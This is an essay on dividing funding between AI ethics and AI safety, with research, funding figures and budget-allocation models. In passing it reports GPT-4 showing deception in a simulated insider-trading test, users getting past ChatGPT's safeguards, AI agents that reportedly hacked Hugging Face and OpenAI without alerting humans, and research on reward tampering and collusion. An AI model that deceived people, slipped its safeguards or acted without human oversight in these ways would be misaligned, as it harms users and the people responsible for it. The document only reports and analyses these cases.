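# Dividing Money and Attention Between AI Safety and AI Ethics When Catastrophic AGI Is Uncertain

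## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and why must anyone choose between them?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and campaigning aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics deals with the harms that current AI systems cause people, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation and poor treatment of workers. AI safety is work to prevent a catastrophe from highly capable AI, especially AI that escapes human control. The harms that AI ethics deals with are already happening, whereas the catastrophe may never come, and nobody can say with much confidence when it would. Anyone with money, working years or influence to spend on AI has to decide how much goes to each field, and that decision depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is, which informed people estimate very differently.

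### The two fields

The mathematician Häggström (2024) says in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis.

In 2016, investigative journalists reported that software for assessing criminals in the United States was racially biased. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) uses the case, in which African-Americans received harsher sentences, to show what people in AI ethics care about. Other ethics researchers audit the algorithms that decide who gets medical care. The Distributed AI Research Institute campaigns for laws that would prevent exploitative labor practices (DAIR, 2023) and make companies disclose what data they trained their models on.

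Safety researchers test whether models deceive people. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment on simulated insider trading in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, showed signs of being able to deceive. Safety researchers also work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want, and on scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems whose work is too complex to check piece by piece.

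Some work belongs to both fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that ethics researchers who ask for transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability (how a model arrives at its output) face the same problem, which is that models are opaque. Häggström borrows another example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users learned to get around the measures meant to stop it from printing racist slurs or instructions for making methamphetamine. People who want less racist AI and people who fear losing control of AI shared the complaint that OpenAI could not reliably control its product.

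### The dispute

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from AI's real problems, and people in AI ethics have repeated the complaint since. Baum (2016) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose. He proposed that both sides push AI researchers to care about social benefit as well as technical progress, study how to stop machines from causing harmful side effects, and help governments make better AI policy. He saw a drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists and a stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people as two cases of the same unsolved technical problem.

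People still have to choose between the two fields, even though Baum was right that some measures serve both. A campaign to change the habits of computer scientists costs money, and plenty of work serves only one field. For example, the journalists' study of sentencing software did nothing to help restrain a superintelligence.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued more modestly that the supposed disconnect between the two sets of concerns is a mistake. They said that policies and collaborations set up now could shape how advanced AI turns out, and that researchers working on present problems could use the forecasting and contingency work of researchers focused on the long term. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) looked for policies that both communities could support without first settling their deeper disagreement.

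On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. DAIR replied on March 31, accusing the signatories of fearmongering and of ignoring data theft, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. It still endorsed some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that existing harms need attention too.

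A few weeks later, according to VentureBeat, members of the main AI ethics conference, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), issued their own statement asking policymakers to use the tools that ethics research had already produced. The signatories were more mixed than the quarrel would suggest. They included Timnit Gebru of DAIR, the safety researchers David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

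Alliances have kept shifting. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, dismissed extinction risk as a ghost story, but she has since endorsed a declaration whose first theme is keeping humans in charge of AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists her beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn of catastrophe.

Open quarrels are rare in the research literature. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field, and 59 seriously tried to connect the two. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for what they measured, since a paper on fair lending may leave out superintelligence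 only because it is irrelevant to the topic. Still, most researchers evidently concentrate on their own work, and the fight is largely over what the public and governments should worry about.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" no longer fit

For years, writers distinguished AI ethics from AI safety by calling ethics near-term and safety long-term. Häggström wants to drop both labels. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI put the median date about three decades away. By 2024, many expert estimates had fallen below ten years, which makes "long-term" an odd label for safety.

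The label "near-term" is not much better. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in *Views on AI aren't binary* that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the pair of labels mixes up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Present-day AI can have distant effects, for example, if an unfair algorithm already in use entrenches inequality for generations.

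Events have since made AI ethics and AI safety even harder to separate. As of December 2026, AI companies run their models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step direction. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that over the summer, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. In September, the heads of Anthropic and other AI companies called for a slowdown.

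"Ethics" and "safety" are also flawed names. Bristow and colleagues object that protecting future people is itself an ethical question, and that someone a biased police algorithm singles out has a safety problem. But both names are widely used, and each refers to a recognizable set of harms, which is enough for a decision about money.

### Catastrophic AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Catastrophic AGI is AGI that would cause a global disaster unless safety work succeeds. Whether to expect it depends on several beliefs that people often conflate when they argue about AI.

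Whether anyone will build AGI is an open question. Häggström argues that a machine could be far more intelligent than people. Evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, and he thinks it would be bizarre if that process had happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

When AGI might arrive is a separate question, and confusing the two has wasted much argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall that after the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of superintelligence, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had never said it was imminent. A disaster fifty years away can still deserve work today, though perhaps less work and of a different kind.

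Häggström fears that AGI would be catastrophic if nobody did the safety work, for two reasons. First, intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Second, nearly every goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, which would put it in conflict with people. He admits that this argument is not a proof. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, think that such warnings are sincere but wrong, and that AI mainly amplifies dangers society already faces, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the root disagreements between the camps is over the chance of AI that people cannot control, which many in AI ethics consider negligible for the foreseeable future.

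The condition "if nobody did the safety work" is easy to overlook. Someone who expects AGI to turn out well because the laboratories will solve alignment in time may still believe in catastrophic AGI as defined here, since the good outcome depends on that work.

Let *p* be the probability that someone builds catastrophic AGI. It is the chance that AGI arrives at all, multiplied by the chance that AGI, once built, would be disastrous without safety work. A person who puts these chances at 80 and 25 percent has a *p* of 20 percent, and so does a person who puts them at 40 and 50 percent. The two disagree about both chances but could still make the same grant, unless they also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, which *p* leaves out.

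### What is scarce, and who chooses

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, but some of these resources are harder to share than others. A foundation that has spent a grant on an audit of hiring software cannot spend it again on alignment. Similarly, an hour of computing time used for one experiment is unavailable for another. Researchers can change fields, but they lose time retraining. Lawmakers have limited time and, as Baum complained in 2016, few experts to advise them, partly because private AI companies pay so well. However, one law can deal with both kinds of harm, so lawmakers do not have to divide their time as strictly as funders divide money.

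Häggström points out that the total amount of public attention may grow, so a gain for AI safety need not be a loss for AI ethics. Suppose the public gives ten units of attention to the risks of AI, five to each field, and a frightening news story raises the total to fourteen. Safety could then rise to eight and ethics to six. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, but there is room for growth. Narayanan and Kapoor report that only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Public attention also isn't allocated according to a plan. By their account, the summer's agent hacks drew a few headlines, while the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, drew far more.

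The people and institutions facing this choice have different resources to divide. A foundation has money, which it can split in any proportion. A ministry has money and some claim on lawmakers' time. A laboratory has money and also decides who gets to use its chips. A young researcher has one career, which is hard to divide, so the decision is closer to either-or.

People dividing money and attention between AI safety and AI ethics need to reason like a careful homeowner with $1,000 for repairs. Her roof already leaks, and the nearby river may flood before she sells the house, which would do $40,000 of damage. The first $500 she spends on the roof saves her $800 in later repairs, and the next $500 saves only $300 more. The first $500 she spends on flood boards would prevent half the flood damage, and the next $500 would prevent another quarter.

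Her *probability* is the chance she gives to a flood, say 1 in 20. *Expected value* is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The first flood boards have a 1 in 20 chance of preventing $20,000 of damage, so their expected value is $1,000. *Marginal return* is the benefit from the next unit of spending, and here it falls as she spends more on the same repair. Her expected savings are as follows.

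| Chance of a flood | All on the roof | Half on each | All on flood boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,100 | $1,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 20 | $1,100 | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,100 | $2,800 | $3,000 |

If the chance of a flood is 1 in 20, the flood is the bigger problem, because its expected damage is $2,000, more than the roof repairs could ever save. She should still split the money, because the second $500 of flood boards would be worth $500 to her, while the first $500 spent on the roof is worth $800. If she had compared only the sizes of the two problems, she would have spent everything on flood boards and ended up $300 worse off.

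Dividing money between AI ethics and AI safety is harder than weighing the risk of a flood. A homeowner can look up how often the river floods and count everything in dollars. No such record exists for AGI, and funders may also disagree about which benefits matter most. Bristow and colleagues observe that safety researchers tend to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers give special weight to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two funders who agreed exactly on *p*, the probability of catastrophic AGI, could therefore still divide a budget differently.

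Other people's spending matters too. If the previous owner had already installed the first $500 worth of flood boards, the homeowner's first $500 on the river would buy only the further quarter, and with a 1 in 20 chance of a flood, that money would be better spent on the roof.

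## How are money and researchers divided now?

A funder of AI work needs to know what others are funding. AI ethics and AI safety publish about the same number of papers, but AI safety probably receives several times as much charitable money, and its biggest funder has increased its giving about sixfold in two years.

### Papers and the people who write them

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those not mainly about either field. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6 percent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

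Roytburg and Miller assigned papers to a field by keywords alone. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so a paper on telling people why an algorithm refused them a loan could count as pure safety, and a study of racial bias could count as mixed because it mentioned testing. When they tried the lists on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model fixed much of this by removing irrelevant papers, but it did not correct relevant papers placed in the wrong category.

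The even split between safety and ethics is a rough guess. The safety share probably overstates work on preventing catastrophe, because the filter also included research on making ordinary models more reliable or less offensive. But Roytburg and Miller also made choices that favored ethics. They left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, and drew about a fifth of their sample from two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT.

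Researchers are even harder to count. The papers had 20,690 authors, but 78 percent of them appeared on only one paper, so the number working full time in either field must be much smaller. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had a mixed record of safety and ethics work.

That last number is hard to reconcile with the study's best-known result, that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' are within their own field. These three percentages are exactly consistent if there are only two groups, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. With two groups of these sizes, random pairing would keep about half of all collaborations within a field, so specialists do favor their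 own field, but half of the regular authors are not specialists.

The abstract adds that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the results are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence on a few people does not come from the division between ethics and safety. Chains of up to five steps connect 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than the 16.9 percent of pairs with one person from each field.

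### Shared and separate problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected almost equal numbers of papers from the two fields, using different kinds of sources for each, so their sample can't be used to compare the fields' sizes. It is more useful for learning what the researchers work on. One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed.

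Ethics researchers are nearly alone in studying people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, software that manages workers, and data collection without consent. Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying AI agents that tamper with their own reward signals, groups of AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Both fields study the opacity of models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use, and ways to teach an AI what people value.

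Ethics and safety researchers often study the same problem for different reasons. An ethics researcher may study how to explain automated decisions so that people can challenge them, while a safety researcher may do so to help engineers monitor and control the model. Both also study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, but ethics researchers worry that it will become unfair, and safety researchers worry that it will stop working properly. A funder of interpretability research therefore can't assume that the money helps both fields equally.

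Papers that connect AI safety and AI ethics mostly concern values and governance, and much less often engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously connected the two fields. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack, though about a fifth of the papers that didn't connect the fields addressed this.

### Where the money goes

The safety figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which estimates how much thirteen funders give. For ethics, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a joint pledge by ten American foundations. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* covers a smaller fund for public interest groups.

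| Source of money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety research, security, and training and recruiting people |
| All thirteen safety funders in Manifund's list, including Coefficient | About $566 million in 2025, about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | The sum of Manifund's estimates, with some double counting |
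| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | A government institute's pooled fund for safety research, with company and charity backers |
| Nvidia | $250 million over five years | The company's valuation of computing time for British research on safe and secure AI agents |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Pledges for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, jobs and security |
| European AI & Society Fund | €2.4 million in 2025 | New grants across Europe |

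The $1.85 billion is a rough figure. Coefficient Giving counts grants when it commits the money, and some last for years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Manifund lists the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, but the foundation had not published a list of these grants by November, and the program also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Another funder, Macroscopic, plans to give as much as $100 million, some of it for animal welfare.

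The ethics figures are even harder to interpret. Spread evenly, the Humanity AI pledge comes to $100 million a year, but it covers subjects well outside AI ethics, such as how schools should use AI. The joint fund has also started small. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million in first awards, including $500,000 for DAIR, and $10 million for an open call. The call launched in September (Humanity AI, 2026). The member foundations also make their own grants under the pledge, and MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes one batch.

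Plenty of other money goes to "AI and society" work that isn't AI ethics. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2025 grants include $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union, partly to test for online discrimination, and $400,000 for software that models carbon removal in the ocean. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI could help them, and most of that money is for neither ethics nor safety.

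Still, the gap in charitable giving looks too wide for bad accounting to explain. AI safety would get more even if AI ethics received $500 million a year, five times Humanity AI's annual rate, and Manifund's 2026 total were twice what it should be. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient gave this year to one new safety organization, Resolution.

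Including government and company spending could change the comparison between safety and ethics. The charitable totals leave out university salaries, regulators who enforce privacy and discrimination law, and teams inside AI companies that work on safety or fairness. The table's two government and company entries are both for safety, as is AI Forge, an American government program that Manifund lists as offering universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Adding up these individual programs would not give a government or company total for either field.

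University salaries may help explain how ethics researchers publish as many papers as safety researchers with so much less charitable money. Safety work can also be expensive. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget more for computing and for salaries high enough to attract the best people. And the conference papers date from 2020 to 2025, before most of the new safety money arrived.

Both fields are tiny compared with the business of making AI more capable. According to TNW, a technology news site, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. That is 200 times the safety giving expected this year. The $370 billion is accumulated wealth, not annual spending, but it gives some idea of how much investors think AI capabilities are worth. It doesn't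 help in choosing between ethics and safety.

### Does a small budget make a field the better buy?

The argument from neglectedness is that a mostly ignored problem is a good place for additional money, because the best opportunities are still available. Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are important and neglected. AI ethics now seems more neglected than AI safety, at least among charitable funders.

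How much the funding gap matters depends on what a bigger budget would achieve. Suppose AI ethics has $100 million a year and AI safety has $1.85 billion, and that doubling either budget would do the same amount of good. Another $1 million raises the ethics budget by 1 percent and the safety budget by about 0.05 percent, so it does roughly 18 times as much good in ethics. But if doubling the safety budget would do 30 times as much good as doubling the ethics budget, the same $1 million is better spent on safety. Someone who thinks catastrophic AGI is likely could easily believe that, and we can't refute it from the budgets alone.

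A field can also be small because there isn't much useful work to pay for, so a small budget alone is no reason to increase it. A better guide is what each field would do with more money.

AI ethics seems to have people ready to use more money. The European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for its grants to hold people accountable for harmful uses of AI, and it funded 15. About three quarters of the applicants were social justice organizations whose main work is not technology, so they often already have staff but need money to take on AI. Some of the other 310 proposals must have been weak, and a fund that is raising money has a reason to stress demand, but it accepted under 5 percent of proposals and probably turned down some good ones.

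AI safety seems to lack people more than money. Manifund estimates that thirteen funders have about 140 full-time AI safety staff between them. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker says in a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that hiring one person fewer usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and that a new hire would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

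Scott Alexander, unconvinced, replied that he could name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder, gives away millions using temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. The Coefficient grantmaker answered that some organizations want a wider range of donors, others could do some good with more money but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them.

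The return on another dollar for AI safety depends on who gives it. Another $10 million for Coefficient might go unspent for a while. The same sum given directly to an organization that is ready to hire could fund work at once, though perhaps on projects that Coefficient would rank lower. For someone choosing a career, the shortage of people makes AI safety look better than its budget suggests, if they have the skills it lacks.

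Some people argue that AI safety needs more money however much it already gets. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) modeled a planner who weighs the economic growth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. A planner with realistic risk aversion would spend a great deal to prevent extinction even if the chance were low, and they conclude that the world badly underinvests in safety. Their model supports the claim that removing the risk is worth a lot, but a donor can't use it to work out how much another $1 million would achieve.

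These comparisons may not last. Ransohoff calculated that if the holders of the $370 billion gave away 10 percent a year, charities of all kinds would receive about $37 billion a year. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would double this year's expected total. Coefficient Giving is also planning for a large increase in funding. It thinks resources are worth more to organizations today than they will be in two years, because hiring and planning take time. If that is right, a safety grant made now could do more good than the size of the field would suggest, because it would help build organizations that can use the later money well.

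## How should a fixed budget be divided if the probability is known?

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget for AI work and a firm estimate of *p*, the probability that someone builds catastrophic AGI. The best division then depends on how much good each field does with the money. The simple model below shows the reasoning with hypothetical numbers.

In the model, one unit of safety work is worth 50 if catastrophic AGI is coming and 0 if it isn't. One unit of ethics work is worth 5 either way, because people suffer present harms whether or not anyone builds AGI. These values can be measured in lives, years of healthy life or anything else the funder cares about, since only the ratio of 50 to 5 affects the division. The model leaves out any help that work in one field gives the other.

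### Constant returns

If returns are constant, meaning the hundredth unit of work does as much good as the first, a unit of safety work has an expected value of 50*p* and a unit of ethics work has a value of 5. The two are equal when *p* is 10 percent, so the whole budget should go to safety if *p* is higher and to ethics if it is lower.

This makes the division very sensitive to small changes in the estimate of *p*. At 9 percent, a unit of safety work is worth 4.5 and the entire budget goes to ethics, but at 11 percent it is worth 5.5 and the entire budget goes to safety.

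Econlib (2008), an economics website, summarizes a 1997 argument by Steven Landsburg that a rational altruist will give to only one charity. Unless donors are both very rich and very generous, their gifts won't turn the world's most important cause into the second most important. Someone with $1,000 to give can therefore treat the returns in both fields as constant and give it all to the field with the higher return. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the exceptions. A very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can use up the best opportunities, so that the rest of the money would do more good elsewhere.

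### Diminishing returns

A more realistic assumption for a large funder is that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the budget.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a research problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. For example, if a problem is equally likely to take $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, and so on to solve, each doubling of the budget adds the same chance of success but costs twice as much as the one before.

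Let *s* be the safety share, the fraction of the budget that goes to safety. The funder wants to make this sum as large as possible:

50*p* ln(*s*) + 5 ln(1 − *s*)

The 50 and the 5 now measure the value of a proportional increase in spending. Spending 1 percent more on safety adds about 0.5 units of value if catastrophic AGI is coming, and spending 1 percent more on ethics adds about 0.05 units whether or not it is.

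At the best division, the last dollar does equal good in both fields, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving it. The marginal return is 50*p*/*s* for safety and 5/(1 − *s*) for ethics. Setting them equal and solving for *s* gives

*s* = 50*p* / (50*p* + 5)

| Probability of catastrophic AGI | Safety share, constant returns | Safety share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 9% |
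| 5% | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | Any share is equally good | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% |

Raising *p* from 9 to 11 percent now increases the safety share of the budget only from 47 to 52 percent. Misjudging *p* also does fairly little harm. A funder who divides the money equally because she thinks *p* is 10 percent, when the evidence supports 20 percent, loses as much value as if she had divided the money correctly but had about 5 percent less of it.

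The logarithm distorts the results at the extremes. It makes the first dollar in each field infinitely valuable, so both fields always get something. Suppose instead that each field already has money equal to a tenth of the funder's budget. At a *p* of 10 percent, the best safety share is still half. But at 1 percent it falls from 9 percent to just under 1 percent, and at 50 percent it rises from 83 to 90 percent. The formula is therefore a better guide for middling probabilities than for very low ones.

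### Uncertainty is not a reason to split

Diminishing returns justify giving to both fields, and would do so even if nothing were uncertain. People often defend the split as a hedge instead, since nobody knows whether the catastrophe will come, but the table shows that this is a mistake. With constant returns, a funder who puts *p* at 50 percent should give everything to safety, even though she could hardly be less sure. If returns are logarithmic, a funder who is certain that catastrophic AGI is coming should still give 9 percent to ethics.

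Hedging makes sense for personal savings because losing the last of one's money hurts far more than losing the first of it. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that hedging is wrong when the choice affects other people's welfare. Snowden concludes that in simple cases donors should maximize the expected benefit by giving to one charity, but accepts that in more realistic cases there may be good reasons to give to several. A donor who splits her money only to be sure of having done some good is acting partly for her own peace of mind.

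Uncertainty about *p* doesn't change much either. Say a funder has two equally trusted advisers who put *p* at 1 percent and 19 percent. The expected value of safety work rises in direct proportion to *p*, so only the average *p* counts. That average is 10 percent, so she should divide the money equally. Averaging the best safety shares for the two estimates, 9 and 66 percent, would wrongly give 37 percent. This holds as long as she will learn nothing more before she spends the money. If she might soon find out which adviser is right, she may do better to keep some of it back.

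### How large should the safety budget be?

Economists have mostly studied how much a whole society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe, not how to divide a fixed budget. The best-known study, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), treats the United States as one typical person who divides income between consuming now and reducing a single risk of extinction about ten years away.

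That person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar would bring as much benefit as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk is the remaining chance of extinction, and the value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what the average person consumes in a year. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

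Jones then makes effectiveness depend on how much society has already spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This figure falls to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

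Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Even 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), nearly 170 times what the thirteen safety funders on Manifund's list expect to give this year.

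The 8.1 percent figure averages the best choices of 10 million planners who each know exactly what they face. A real government has to pick one level of spending without that knowledge, and averaging the planners' choices may not give the best level, just as averaging the two advisers' shares did not.

The 15.8 percent also seems too high for the assumptions behind it. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The model apparently treats ten years of lost consumption as if it were one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finding from computer security by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected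 loss. Here that would be about 22 percent of one year's GDP, or roughly 2 percent a year for ten years.

If the cost of all ten years of spending is counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. It becomes positive once the risk passes about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent it is about 8 percent of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, but the questions were not specifically about the next ten years. So enormous spending could still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than 1 percent or the money can be spent more effectively.

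In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume more effective spending than Jones does. They judge that a ten-year American program against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, would lower the chance of a disaster killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, and after a steep discount because the benefit comes ten years later, the program is worth at least $646 billion. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.005 percentage points. The two calculations cover different disasters, but the gap of more than twentyfold mostly reflects different guesses about how much spending reduces risk.

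Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers than Jones. They find that a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent. Part of the reason is that they expect the economy to grow by 30 percent a year if all goes well, so extinction would destroy a very rich future. With growth of 5 percent, the 87.5 percent falls to 71 percent. Their figures are also for removing the danger completely, whereas Jones's planner pays only for the reduction that money can buy.

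Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Even a selfish one might prefer to trade with people, or to take only part of what they produce so that they keep producing. Thompson thinks the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor escape to a rival, and that the system cares little about the future. This is a reason for a lower *p*. In the running model, lowering *p* from 20 to 10 percent reduces the safety share from 67 to 50 percent.

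These calculations can't settle how to divide money between safety and ethics because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, growth models of this kind weigh safety against consumption. Suppose that another dollar of safety work prevents $5 of expected harm and another dollar of ethics work prevents $8. Society should then consume less and spend more on both, but a funder with a fixed budget should put the next dollar into ethics.

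Gan's own model divides an AI company's computing power among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers, so it doesn't cover ethics work either. Gan also cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That would set a combined minimum but leave open how to divide the money between the two.

### Nobody knows how well safety work works

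Readers may object that the 50 in the running model is made up. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, as Gan (2026) says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and regulators will have to write rules before anyone finds out. In one of Gan's scenarios, a regulator promises both to keep the monthly risk below a limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. The regulator can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

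But funders have to make some judgment about it. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* argues that people choose between problems anyway, so they already have an implicit view of when the work is worthwhile. Someone who gives everything to ethics because safety work is too uncertain is treating its expected value as low. It is better to write down a number that other people can criticize.

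The value assigned to a unit of work can be an average. If a unit of safety work has an even chance of being worth 100 or nothing when catastrophic AGI is coming, its expected value is 50, and the formula stays the same. Ethics work needs a similar guess, since a company may change how it hires after an audit of its hiring software, or it may ignore the audit. Unlike a funder of safety work, though, the audit's funder can usually learn the result within a few years.

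Using averages overstates the value of safety work if that work is least effective when catastrophe is most likely, which seems quite possible. If advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, catastrophe is more likely and research progresses more slowly than if control turns out to be easy. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. In the hard case, *p* is 19 percent and a unit of safety work is worth 25. In the easy case, *p* is 1 percent and a unit is worth 75. The averages are still 10 percent and 50, but the expected value of a unit of safety work is 2.75 instead of 5, and the best safety share falls from 50 to 35 percent. Funders should therefore ask how much a project would help if AI proved hard to control, since most of the risk comes from that case.

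### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the lives of everyone who might ever be born count, extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of preventing it can outweigh everything else. If the 50 in the running model is replaced with 50 million, a *p* of one in a million is enough to give safety 91 percent of the budget. Anyone who could describe a big enough disaster could then persuade the funder to stop helping people today. In the limiting case, described by Growiec and Prettner, future welfare counts as much as present welfare, however distant it is, and a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value.

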